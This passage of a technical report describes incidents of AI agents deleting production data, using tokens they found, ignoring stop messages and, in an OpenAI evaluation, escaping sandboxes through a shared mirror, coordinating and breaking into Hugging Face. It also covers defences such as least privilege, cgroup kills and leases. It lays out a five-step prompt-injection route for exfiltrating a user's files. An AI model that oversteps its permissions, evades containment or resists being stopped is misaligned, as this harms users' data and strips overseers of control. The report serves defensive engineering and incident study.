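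The agent's own explanation is poor evidence of the cause, because a model writes such an account afterwards, in response to a question. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent generated text saying that it had "panicked instead of thinking". It had also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database to an earlier state, but he then recovered the data himself.

The development agent should not have had permission to change the production database. Replit began separating development and production databases automatically, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Masad also offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation, NDTV reported. Of these measures, only separating the databases would have protected the data without the freeze.

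### Amazon's Kiro

In December 2025, engineers at AWS let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that customers used. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report that cited people familiar with the matter and was summarised by Reuters in The Standard.

Amazon disputes much of this. It says the incident briefly interrupted one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 geographic regions, and attributes it to "misconfigured access controls", not AI. It says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization by default and that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

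Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* reports that, according to employees, Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. The employees also described a second incident and said the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval in either case, although such changes normally require it. Amazon denies that a second event affected AWS.

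The two sides disagree about blame, but in both accounts an agent acted through an engineer's role that had too many permissions. Preventing this outage required a role that could not delete the environment, or at least could not do so without a second person's approval. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, a version of the two-key lock that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

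The same role can be riskier for an agent than for a person, although Amazon is right that a person with that role could have caused the same outage. An experienced engineer would seldom delete a working environment to fix a fault in it, so an excessive permission can go unnoticed for years. An agent that treats deletion as a reasonable repair may use that permission the first time it runs.

The argument resumed in March 2026, after several outages of Amazon's website and app. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) cites other outlets' reports that internal documents originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that someone removed the reference before a meeting about the outages. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that its systems had let a user's error affect more than it should have.

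### A token on a developer's machine

On 24 April 2026, an agent running in the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent was working on a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*.

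In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, published by the hosting company Railway, Abdelwahab describes an agent that deleted a database as a step towards fixing something unrelated. Nobody had given the agent a way to delete databases, but it found a Railway token on the developer's machine and used it to send a deletion request from the command line. Railway's system carried out the request because the token was valid.

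In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane blames the agent, Railway's interface and an industry that advertises safety faster than it delivers it. Railway accepted part of this criticism. It offered tokens limited to one project or even one environment, but the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice clear, and the easiest route gave access to the whole account.

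A token limited to the staging environment would have made the agent's request fail. Railway delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours, during which the customer could cancel them, but deletions requested by programs took effect immediately. Railway recovered the data. Its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announces that the company extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs.

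An agent can cause this kind of loss without finding a stray token. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code when a setup mistake on a new laptop caused the software to misidentify which resources were live. The agent deleted the real site, including a database with years of course data, Nolan reports. AWS helped him restore it. Because Grigorev had let the agent both plan the changes and carry them out, preventing the deletion would have required laptop credentials without the right to delete the live system.

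### What an approved destination allows

The agents in those cases destroyed data, but an agent with excess authority can also leak it. In Anthropic's internal exercise, Claude Code sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. An ordinary-looking email asked an employee to run a ready-made prompt, which placed the harmful instruction among routine setup steps. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same.

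The leak required permission to read the key file and permission to contact the outside address. The task needed neither permission, and removing either would have stopped all 24 transfers.

Most agents need some network access, so operators keep a list of approved destinations, and a proxy blocks traffic to any other. But an entry usually identifies only a server, and the service running there may have dozens of functions and millions of customers. Approving a code-sharing site so that an agent can download a library may also allow the agent to publish files there. After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude once tried to put the same report on a public code-sharing site, and Anthropic's classifier blocked the attempt.

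Anthropic learned of a similar gap in Claude Cowork from an outside report. The product's proxy had to allow traffic to Anthropic's own servers, because the agent can't work without the model. An attacker could use that route as follows:

1. The attacker places a file in the user's folder, containing hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account.
2. The agent reads the file and follows the instructions.
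3. It sends the user's other files to Anthropic's file storage service, using the attacker's key.
4. The proxy recognises an approved address and lets the request through.
5. The files arrive in the attacker's account.

Anthropic concluded that an approved destination works like a capability. Its list of approved destinations let the agent upload to any Anthropic account whose key it had, although the list had seemed to permit only conversations with the model.

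To close the gap, Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that forwards a request to Anthropic's servers only if the request carries the token issued to that session. The proxy rejects the attacker's key, so the agent can no longer upload files to the attacker's account. The proxy has to run inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers.

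The agent can still do anything the session's token allows, so the token needs narrow rights too. Per-session tokens are also harder to use with other companies' services, which may not issue them. In that case, the operator's proxy can remove any key the agent supplies and attach one that works for a single account. Package services need the same care because many accept uploads as well as downloads, and a shared package service was involved in an incident at OpenAI in 2026.

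### Measuring the excess

OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent, makes at least 15 tools available in every session, whatever the task. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) reports that an agent summarising a document used one of them, and describes this as a 15-fold excess. By the paper's own classification, however, a summary may need three tools, which makes the excess over what the task needs five-fold.

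In a test with 100 tasks, an agent had an average of 13 tools available per task and called about one. The tasks were short and came from a fixed set of templates, so the result is weak evidence of how many tools an agent would use in an eight-hour repair job. The number of tools is also only a rough measure of authority, because a shell counts as one tool but can do the work of most of the others.

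Tu and Tu measured authority by its effects. They scored every action from 0 to 1 on six scales:

- changing data;
- running code;
- reaching outside the environment;
- reading secrets;
- affecting many things at once;
- leaving lasting changes.

For each task, they also set the highest score that the work could justify on each scale. Excess authority is the amount by which an agent's highest score on a scale exceeds that limit. An agent that edits a file when the user asked only for a suggested fix has excess authority on the first scale, even if the edit is correct.

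The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on 1,500 practice tasks, rewarding it for finishing the work and penalising excess authority. The original and trained versions each made 2,896 attempts at 500 tasks kept out of training, with the same written instruction to use as little authority as possible. Excess-authority errors fell from 132 to 23, or from 4.56 to 0.79 percent of attempts. The share of attempts completed safely rose from 64 to 98 percent, so the model didn't reduce its errors by refusing to work.

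These are the results of the best of three training runs. On a smaller set of tasks, that run completed 98 percent safely and the other two about 86 percent. The tasks were also synthetic and shared a format with the training tasks. An outside benchmark, ToolPrivBench, gave a less favourable picture. In its 544 scenarios, an ordinary tool and a more powerful one can each do the job, and the ordinary one may fail temporarily. The percentages show how often the model used the more powerful tool:

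| ToolPrivBench prompt | Untrained model | After 1,500 tasks | After 400 further tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 45.2% | 45.0% | 38.1% |
| With an instruction to limit privilege | 41.2% | 37.9% | 26.7% |

The original training did not change how often the model used unnecessary privilege under the standard prompt. The rate fell clearly only after training on 400 further tasks, half of which imitated the benchmark's style. Even then, the model used unnecessary privilege in more than a quarter of scenarios when explicitly told not to.

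The overnight agent faces a temporary failure when the package mirror goes down. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tested whether labels showing how much privilege each tool carries would help in that situation. Each agent had several standard tools and three riskier ones, any of which could complete the task, and the first call to each standard tool failed. The labels often only delayed the switch to a riskier tool. Combining them with an instruction to prefer the least privilege worked better.

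### Restraint or removal

An operator can try to make an agent use its authority carefully, by training the model or reviewing its actions, or can take the authority away. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) argues that taking it away is a fundamentally different kind of protection. Removing a tool makes misusing it impossible, while persuading a model not to use the tool only makes misuse less likely, and an attacker may be able to raise that likelihood again.

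Removing a tool limits an agent only if the underlying authority disappears with it. The PocketOS agent had no tool for deleting databases, but it had a shell and could read a valid token. Sidik and Rokach's system had a similar gap. It checked tool calls passing from the model to the agent's software, but in one agent framework, shell commands ran on the host and bypassed that check.

Removing unneeded permissions protects least when the task needs the dangerous one. Sidik and Rokach tested their system on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in emails and other material the agent reads. Restricting and checking tools lowered the attackers' success rate only from 90.3 to 88.9 percent. An agent that pays bills must be able to send money, so removing its unneeded tools doesn't stop it from paying the wrong person.

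Automatic review can catch some of those actions. When Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 overeager actions from real sessions, it caught about 83 percent. Because the sample is small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed change doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history.

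The same classifier did slightly better on the planted commands, but Tu and Tu cite an outside stress test in which it missed up to 81 percent of the dangerous actions. In that test, 36.8 percent of actions never reached the classifier because they took routes it didn't cover. The miss rate therefore depends heavily on the kind of action, and a rate measured elsewhere can't guarantee much about a particular night.

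Each method acts on a different part of the expected loss. If p is the chance that the agent attempts a disastrous action in a night, m the share of such attempts that review misses, and h the damage, then

expected loss per night = p × m × h.

Training lowers the chance of a harmful attempt (p), review lowers the share of attempts that get through (m), and removing a permission lowers the harm an attempt can do (h). If the chance is 1 in 10,000 and the database is worth $500,000, as guessed earlier, the expected loss without review is $50 a night. Review that catches 83 percent of attempts reduces it to $8.50. If training also reduced attempts as much as it did on Tu and Tu's own tasks, the expected loss would fall to about $1.50.

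On those numbers, restraint looks cheaper than narrow permissions, which are assumed to ruin $20 of work a night. But the calculation assumes the two safeguards fail independently. A trained model will mostly avoid obviously harmful actions, so the harmful actions it still takes may be plausible ones that a classifier also approves. An attacker can raise both p and m by making a harmful request look like the user's own, as the credentials exercise did. The worst case is still a $500,000 loss, which a small company may not survive, even if such losses are rare.

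The $20 is also an average over all the permissions, and removing some of them costs almost nothing. Repairing tests never requires the live customer database, so withholding access to it won't cause a night's work to be lost. Network access is harder to remove because the agent needs to download libraries.

Sidik and Rokach provide some direct evidence that the methods catch different failures. They gave an agent 100 hostile tasks. The model refused 54, their system blocked the tool calls in 38, and the other eight produced no dangerous calls. A weaker model generated dangerous commands that the main model had refused, and the system blocked those too. The learned part of their system was supposed to work out the minimum set of tools for each task, but in testing it chose the same single tool for everything, and handwritten rules had to replace it.

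Tu and Tu recommend keeping permission checks and sandboxes around a trained model, and Anthropic advises building the containment first, then steering the model within it. Once the developer has narrowed the overnight agent's permissions, a classifier can automatically review the actions the agent is still allowed to take, such as installing libraries and saving changes to its branch. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of tool calls, the rate Anthropic measured, it would block about six of the night's 1,440 calls by mistake, and the agent could usually find another way to do each one.

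## How to stop an agent and everything it has started

Narrow permissions and automatic review reduce the harm an agent can do, but somebody may still have to stop it. By 2 a.m., the overnight agent might have started a test run with forty processes, rented two machines and queued a deletion request. Killing its harness ends the agent loop, so the model chooses no further actions, but the tests and machines keep running and the queued deletion can still happen.

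### Signals and orphaned processes

Linux stops a process by sending it a signal, a short notice that the kernel delivers. A program can catch the signal SIGTERM and save its work before exiting, or ignore it. SIGKILL ends the process without running any more of its code, and no process can catch, block or ignore it, according to *signal(7)* in the Linux manual pages. If a script ignores SIGTERM, every program it launches starts out ignoring SIGTERM too.

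Most Linux systems use systemd to start and supervise services. According to the *systemd.kill(5)* manual page, systemd stops a service by sending SIGTERM, waiting for a set delay and then sending SIGKILL to any remaining processes. The delay lets a healthy program shut down properly, but it also gives a runaway agent time to do more damage. An agent making 30 requests a minute could make 45 more during a 90-second delay.

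Killing a process doesn't kill its children. The kernel gives each orphan a new parent, usually the first process on the system. Some programs use this to run in the background by starting a child that starts a grandchild and then exits. The kernel patch *prctl* explains that the service manager then loses track of the grandchild. The patch lets a manager register as a "subreaper", which makes it the new parent of any orphans among its descendants. A process can also set itself up to receive a signal when its parent dies, but each process has to do this for itself, and most test tools never do.

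When systemd stops a service, by default it kills every process in the service's control group. An operator can configure it to kill only the main process, but the manual advises against this because the other processes keep running while systemd lists the service as stopped.

### The race against new processes

A supervisor that kills processes one at a time can lose to a program that keeps starting new ones:

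1. The supervisor reads the list of processes and finds 101, 102 and 103.
2. It kills 101 and 102.
3. Process 103 starts process 104.
4. The supervisor kills 103 and reaches the end of its list, with 104 still running.

It can read the list again, but a fork bomb may survive every round. The signal may also kill the wrong program, because if process 102 exits by itself, the kernel may give its number to an unrelated process before the signal arrives.

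Freezing the group first removes the race. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2*, writing 1 to a group's cgroup.freeze file stops every process in the group and in the groups below it, including any child that appears during the freeze. Once the kernel reports that the freeze is complete, nothing in the group can fork. SIGKILL still kills a frozen process, and so does SIGTERM if the program has no special handling for it. A program that catches SIGTERM has to run its own code to respond, so it can't respond until someone unfreezes it.

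In a comment on the LWN article *A "kill" button for control groups* (2021), systemd developer Lennart Poettering explained why systemd didn't freeze a service's processes before killing them. The supervisor has to wait for the freeze to finish, and a process blocked in a system call can delay that for a long time. He thought a forced kill should always be quick, since its purpose is to clear away broken programs.

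Brauner (2021), in *cgroup: introduce cgroup.kill*, added a way to kill a whole group without waiting. When an administrator writes 1 to the group's cgroup.kill file, the kernel sends SIGKILL to every process in the group and the groups below it. In Brauner's version, the kernel set a flag on the group before it began and cleared the flag when it finished. The kernel checked the flag just before completing each fork and, if it was set, killed the new child immediately.

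In January 2025, Heo noticed that a child process could still survive a group kill. After the parent passed its last check for a kill signal, the kernel could finish killing the group and clear the flag before the fork completed. The child then survived because the flag was gone. Butt fixed this by replacing the flag with a counter that goes up with every group kill. The kernel now records the counter when a fork starts and kills the child if the counter has changed by the end.

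After any kill, the supervisor should read the "populated" entry in the group's cgroup.events file, which changes to 0 when no live processes remain. The supervisor may need to repeat the kill on an older kernel, and a process waiting for a faulty disk can take a while to die on any kernel.

For the overnight agent, the supervisor should kill the whole night group. If it killed only night/tools, the harness would report the failure to the model, which might start the same tests again. The supervisor must run outside the group, because cgroup.kill would otherwise kill it too.

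### What survives the process

A group kill reaches only the processes in that group on that machine. Much of what an agent starts can continue without them:

| What survives | Why it continues | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled job | A separate service starts it at the set time | Remove the job and disable the agent's account |
| Rented machine | The cloud provider keeps it running | Have the broker shut down every machine on its list |
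| Copy on another computer | That computer has its own kernel | Kill its control group there, or let its permission expire |
| Issued credential | The service accepts it from anyone who has it | Have the issuer revoke it |
| Queued request | The receiving service has stored it | Cancel it before the service acts on it |
| Sent message | The recipient already has it | Send a correction |

Revoking a credential may not end all the access it gave. A cloud provider may already have issued temporary credentials in exchange for a key, and these last for hours. A database connection usually stays open after someone changes the password. So the operator also has to end existing sessions.

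Some agent software restarts by design. The open-source agent OpenClaw installs its central program as a system service to keep it running, and the service manager may restart it if someone kills only the process. According to OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026), eligible interrupted tasks also resume after a restart. Closing the Claude Cowork app only postpones a faulty scheduled task, because Cowork runs the tasks it skipped when the user opens the app again, as Willison noted in February 2026.

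Anthropic warns that an instruction planted in an agent's memory or working files loads again every time the agent starts. After an attack, the developer should restart the agent from clean copies of those files.

### An order of shutdown

A script could stop the overnight agent in six steps:

1. Block all outgoing traffic at the proxy, including connections that are already open.
2. Freeze the night group.
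3. Revoke the agent's credentials and end the sessions opened with them.
4. Cancel queued requests and stop the rented machines, keeping their disks.
5. Copy the evidence.
6. Kill the night group and check that it is empty.

The block comes first because the proxy is outside the sandbox and works even if a stuck process delays the freeze. The block also cuts the harness off from the model, so the agent can't choose new actions. The rented machines must use the same proxy or have their own block.

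Freezing the agent before revoking its credentials prevents it from looking for other credentials, as the agent in Anthropic's incident log did after an authentication error. Revocation should also come before shutting down the machines, because a copy of the agent that nobody knows about could use the credentials to start replacement machines. The broker keeps its own credential, which it needs to shut down the machines.

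Killing the processes destroys their memory, which may hold the only record of the latest commands and part of the conversation. While the group is frozen, the supervisor can copy that memory, the scratch volume and the group's resource counts. The records at the proxy and the broker are more trustworthy because the agent can't edit them. A virtual machine makes evidence harder to collect. Anthropic found that the one around Claude Cowork kept out companies' security monitoring software, so administrators had to retrieve event logs afterwards. The developer should therefore set up logging before the first night's run.

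A different order is better in some emergencies. If the agent is deleting local files, blocking the network won't help, so the supervisor should kill the group at once and accept the loss of evidence. It should do the same when memory runs out, because frozen processes keep the memory they hold. If a stranger has obtained a credential, revoking it comes first, because stopping the agent doesn't keep the stranger from using it. If the rented machines are flooding someone else's server, the broker should stop them first.

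None of this is necessary for an agent that is working normally and has only reached its budget, because the harness can finish the current step, save its work and exit.

The developer should write and test the script in advance. A person woken at 3 a.m. may skip a step or start looking for the fault while the agent is still running. Knight Capital's failed attempt to fix a system that was still trading shows why stopping should come before any repair.

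### Stops that need nobody awake

The simplest trigger for the shutdown script is a timeout, such as the ten-minute limit on each command, but a timeout ends healthy work as well as faulty work.

A watchdog checks for regular messages from a program and acts when they stop. When a systemd service misses the deadline for a message, systemd by default sends it SIGABRT, a signal that normally ends the process and saves a copy of its memory. This works for a frozen program, but it doesn't stop a runaway agent that is still running and sending messages on time.

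A watchdog can look for progress instead. OpenClaw's *Command queue* describes a clock that detects when a session has stalled. A successful tool call resets the clock, but repeated requests to the model and failed tool calls don't. The clock can therefore catch an agent stuck in retries, but not one that is deleting the wrong files, because every successful deletion counts as progress. OpenClaw may also respond to a stall by aborting the turn and trying to continue the task, which helps finish the work but doesn't contain the agent.

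A circuit breaker sits between a program and a service and counts failures. After a set number, it refuses all requests for a while, then lets one through as a test. If the test succeeds, normal traffic resumes. Suppose the breaker in front of the package mirror starts refusing requests after five failures and allows one test every ten minutes. If the mirror is down for the full eight hours, the breaker lets through at most 5 + 48 = 53 of the agent's requests, compared with the 14,420 that the agent's rate limit allows.

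Resuming automatically makes sense when a service is down, but not when the agent is doing harm. If the breaker opens because the agent has tried three times to delete something it didn't create, the breaker should stay open until a person has looked at the log.

A lease is a permission that expires unless the supervisor renews it, so it can stop a copy that the supervisor can no longer reach. The other methods need a working component to notice the problem and intervene, and the Xerox stop packet had to reach every machine.

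### A five-minute lease when the network fails

Suppose each rented machine has a five-minute lease, which it tries to renew every minute. A timer on the machine freezes the agent when the lease expires. The timer runs under an account the agent can't control. The services the agent uses also check the lease on every request.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2:00:00 | The machine renews its lease until 2:05:00 |
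| 2:00:30 | The machine loses contact with the supervisor |
| 2:01 to 2:04 | Four renewals fail while the agent keeps working |
| 2:05:00 | The lease expires and the timer freezes the agent |
| 2:06:00 | The supervisor may give the work to another machine |
| 2:20:00 | Contact returns, and the supervisor resumes the agent or shuts the machine down if another has taken over |

If contact had returned at 2:03:30, the renewal at 2:04 would have succeeded and the agent would have continued without a break. With these settings, an outage of less than three minutes never stops the agent, and one of four minutes or more always does. A runaway agent could keep acting for up to five minutes after its last renewal. In that time it could send the mirror up to 170 requests, given a burst of 20 requests and a rate of 30 a minute.

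The two computers' clocks don't need to show the same time, because each computer only measures five minutes. The machine has to count from the moment it requests a renewal, and the supervisor from the moment it grants one. A slow reply shortens the time the machine can use, but the machine never runs past the expiry time the supervisor has recorded. The extra minute before the supervisor reassigns the work allows for clocks that run at slightly different speeds.

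The services need to check the lease themselves because a request sent at 2:04:59 may arrive after the lease has expired. If they do, a parent agent can safely reclaim a silent sub-agent's allowance once the lease expires.

A lease won't stop a runaway agent that is still in contact with its supervisor if the supervisor renews the lease automatically. The supervisor should therefore check the agent's spending, refused requests and recent deletions before each renewal.

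A shorter lease stops a lost agent sooner but causes more false stops. Suppose a false stop ruins a night's work, which costs $200. Suppose also that on one night in 1,000 the agent runs away while the supervisor can't reach it, and does $100 of damage a minute until its lease expires. With invented but plausible outage rates, the average costs per night are:

| Lease | Nights with a false stop | False stops | Damage before expiry | Total | Total if a false stop costs $5 |
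|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 in 5 | $40.00 | $0.10 | $40.10 | $1.10 |
| 5 minutes | 1 in 50 | $4.00 | $0.50 | $4.50 | $0.60 |
| 30 minutes | 1 in 500 | $0.40 | $3.00 | $3.40 | $3.01 |

The 30-minute lease is the cheapest if every false stop ruins the night's work, but the five-minute lease is better if the agent can resume where it left off and a false stop costs only $5. The cost of a false stop depends mostly on whether the supervisor freezes or kills the agent. Zheng and colleagues warn that killing the agent loses the model's context. Freezing the agent keeps the context, although the harness may have to reconnect to the model afterwards.

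### Why a typed request isn't a dependable stop

Many people supervise agents by watching and interrupting them, which works only if the interruption stops the agent. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she approved. According to her posts, quoted by Willison (2026), this had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software compacted the conversation, replacing earlier parts with a summary, and the instruction to wait disappeared.

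The agent began deleting her email. Her screenshot shows that she typed "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m., "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it. It stopped only when she killed all the processes there, according to a later message she sent the agent, which IBTimes UK reproduced in *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

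The messages may have reached the agent too late to stop the deleting. OpenSkyNet's *Command Queue* (2026), a copy of OpenClaw's documentation from that January, describes a default setting that held new messages until the current run had ended, so an ordinary message asking the agent to stop deleting would wait until the deleting was over. It isn't clear which setting Yue's agent used.

OpenClaw can also recognise certain stop phrases and abort the run without involving the model. Just after the incident, OpenClaw (2026) added more of these phrases, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that". The phrase has to be the whole message, so "stop, that's my real inbox" would still reach the model as ordinary text. By default, OpenClaw now delivers such text before the model's next decision but lets commands that are already running finish, so a script that deletes ten thousand emails could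 run to the end.

Stopping background processes requires a separate command. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* advises users to ask the agent to run that command, which means relying on the program they are trying to stop.

Even if a stop message arrives in time, the model may not obey it. In some tests, models have interfered with stop instructions they could alter. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, requires the company's own models to accept shutdown. Training a model to follow such a rule would make interference less likely, but it wouldn't help with a delayed message or a script already running.

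A reliable way to stop an agent acts on the harness, the processes and the credentials without going through the model. Replit's *Message Queue* partly separates stopping the agent from sending it messages, with a queue for messages that can wait and a Pause button that stops the agent's work loop. The operator also needs a way to stop the agent from another device. Email providers usually let users revoke a program's access from any device, so Yue could probably have used her phone to revoke OpenClaw's access to her account and prevent further deletions.

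### Stopping in the middle of a change

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, the obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. An agent that repairs tests wouldn't normally count as high-risk, but a safe state is a useful standard for it too, because killing an agent halfway through a change can leave a half-installed library, a database with only some of its records converted, or a rented machine that nobody has recorded.

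Databases solve part of this with transactions, which group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If the agent dies before completing a transaction, the database undoes the changes in it. If the supervisor freezes the agent instead, the transaction stays open, and other users may have to wait for the records it has locked. The supervisor should therefore close the agent's database connections soon after the freeze, or the database should limit how long a transaction can stay idle.

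A program can update a file by writing a new version beside the old one and swapping them in a single step, so an interruption leaves either the complete old version or the complete new one. Sandlock's copy-on-write also lets the supervisor discard every change an interrupted command made in its workspace.

No single transaction covers several outside services. If the agent stops after requesting a cloud machine but before the reply arrives, the machine may or may not exist. The broker can give every request a unique number and record the request before sending it. After a stop, it compares its records with the provider's list of machines. If the provider recognises repeated numbers, the broker can resend the request without renting a second machine.

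The broker can also record how to undo each action. Suppose the agent rented a machine, created a test database on it and changed the project's settings to use that database. Once the agent was stopped, the supervisor would undo these actions in reverse order by restoring the settings, deleting the database and then shutting down the machine. Shutting down the machine first would leave the project pointing at a database that no longer exists.

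An automatic rollback can do harm if other people have been working on the same things. Restoring yesterday's copy of a shared database would erase every change made since, including those by customers. The supervisor should automatically undo only what the agent alone created or changed, and let a person decide what to do about the rest.

An agent that works in small steps leaves less to undo when it is stopped. If the overnight agent commits each repaired test separately to its branch, stopping it at 2 a.m. loses only the repair in progress. The developer can keep the earlier repairs and restart the agent from the last commit that passed its tests.

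## From first alert to shutdown: the OpenAI evaluation incident of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI reached the internet through a shared internal service and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using sandboxes, network restrictions and monitoring, and its staff had investigated an alert about the evaluation 22 days before they began to shut the evaluation down. OpenAI described the events in a technical report that August.

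The evaluation, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that it never meant to release, and the research model did most of the damage. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests because they would have hidden what the models could do. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to their tasks and tried to steal them.

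Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some may have been impossible. These 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. The longer agents worked, the more likely they were to probe their sandboxes, and OpenAI allowed some of them far more reasoning tokens than its customers get. A smaller token budget would probably have made the incident less likely, but it would have weakened a test meant to measure the most a model can do.

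### The limits around the evaluation

| Limit | Purpose | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| A separate container for each run | Give the agent a working computer and isolate it | Many containers could reach the same services |
| No direct internet access | Prevent uncontrolled outgoing traffic and contact with prohibited destinations | Some of those services had internet access of their own |
| A package mirror | Let agents install libraries without contacting public servers | The mirror fetched files from the internet on the agents' behalf |
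| Monitoring | Show what each model did on the network | People still had to decide what an alert meant |

Depending on the task, some runs had no network tools, while others could read web pages through a centrally controlled cache. OpenAI says it balanced security against usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

All of these limits depended on the package mirror. Many research workloads shared this mirror and logged in to it with the same credential. The runs were in separate containers, but agents could use the mirror to share what they learned. Greenblatt (2026), of the research group Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes cooperated this way between 7 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The simple damage formula fails when agents cooperate like this.

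A shared credential makes it harder to trace a request to one run. If an operator revokes the credential to stop a single agent, every other workload that uses it loses access too.

OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads in early July, after agents had taken control of the mirror. It also restricted the requests that agents could send. But agents got out through the rebuilt mirror again within about a day of the evaluations resuming. Removing the credential had not solved the larger problem, which was that agents in the sandboxes could still reach a service with internet access. Like Hardy's compiler, the mirror had authority that the programs using it lacked.

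The overnight agent's package mirror has the same weakness. The developer could fill a private mirror with the project's libraries before leaving, then cut the mirror's internet connection. If the agent needed a library that wasn't there, it would have to wait until morning.

### Twenty-two days from alert to shutdown

The times in this table are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
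| Around 26 May | An internal team notices an agent exchanging messages through the mirror, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of the mirror |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace the activity to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
| 4 July | Heavy agent activity makes the mirror unavailable |
| 5 July | Responders discover the intrusion, take the mirror offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
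| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume with a rebuilt mirror |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
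| 20 July | OpenAI blocks all new runs and finds evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds a further copy of a model from the same family still running and shuts it down |

The delays follow from these dates and from the more exact times in the two companies' accounts:

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| First alert, 27 June | Mirror taken offline, 5 July | 8 days |
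| First alert, 27 June | Responders begin stopping runs, 19 July | 22 days |
| Renewed internet access, 8 July | Responders begin stopping runs, 19 July | Nearly 12 days |
| First data taken from Hugging Face's production systems, 11 July | Second alert, 19 July | 8 days 7 hours |
| Second alert, 19 July | Responders begin stopping runs, 19 July | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Responders begin stopping runs, 19 July | Last known copy shut down, 29 July | 10 days |

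Detection took little more than a day, counting from 26 June, when agents took control of the mirror. The evaluation then continued for three weeks, mostly because people who knew about some of the activity didn't think it called for ending the evaluation.

OpenAI doesn't explain the decision of 27 June. One likely reason is that a hacking test produces hostile-looking traffic even when it goes as planned. But the staff noticed that agents were using the mirror to communicate and to reach other parts of the network, neither of which the test required.

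The outage on 4 July gave responders a second chance to stop the evaluations. They now found an unauthorised account and an intruder with administrator rights, so they knew that the mirror was compromised. But they treated the problem mainly as a fault in the mirror. They repaired it, reported the flaw to its manufacturer, and two days later let the evaluations resume with the agents that had exploited the flaw. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet appreciate the significance of the agents' communication.

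Hugging Face ended the attack on its systems. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the last recovered action was on 13 July, after the company's security team had cut network access. By then, agents had run code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. They had gone from running code on one worker to having administrator access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

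Hugging Face had trouble recognising the attack too. Noze reports that several of the company's security tools had produced signals, but that nobody had combined them or raised their priority while the attack was running. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the filters on commercial AI models blocked the company's attempts to analyse the attack because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company used an open model on its own machines instead, and advises others to have one ready before an incident.

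OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. The alert two days later concerned OpenAI's own systems. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation.

Agents caused harm in the hours after the second alert. At 14:43, they were using stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own monitoring tool. By 16:48, an agent had created an administrator account. At 17:34, three minutes before responders began stopping the runs, an agent solved a task in the way the evaluation intended.

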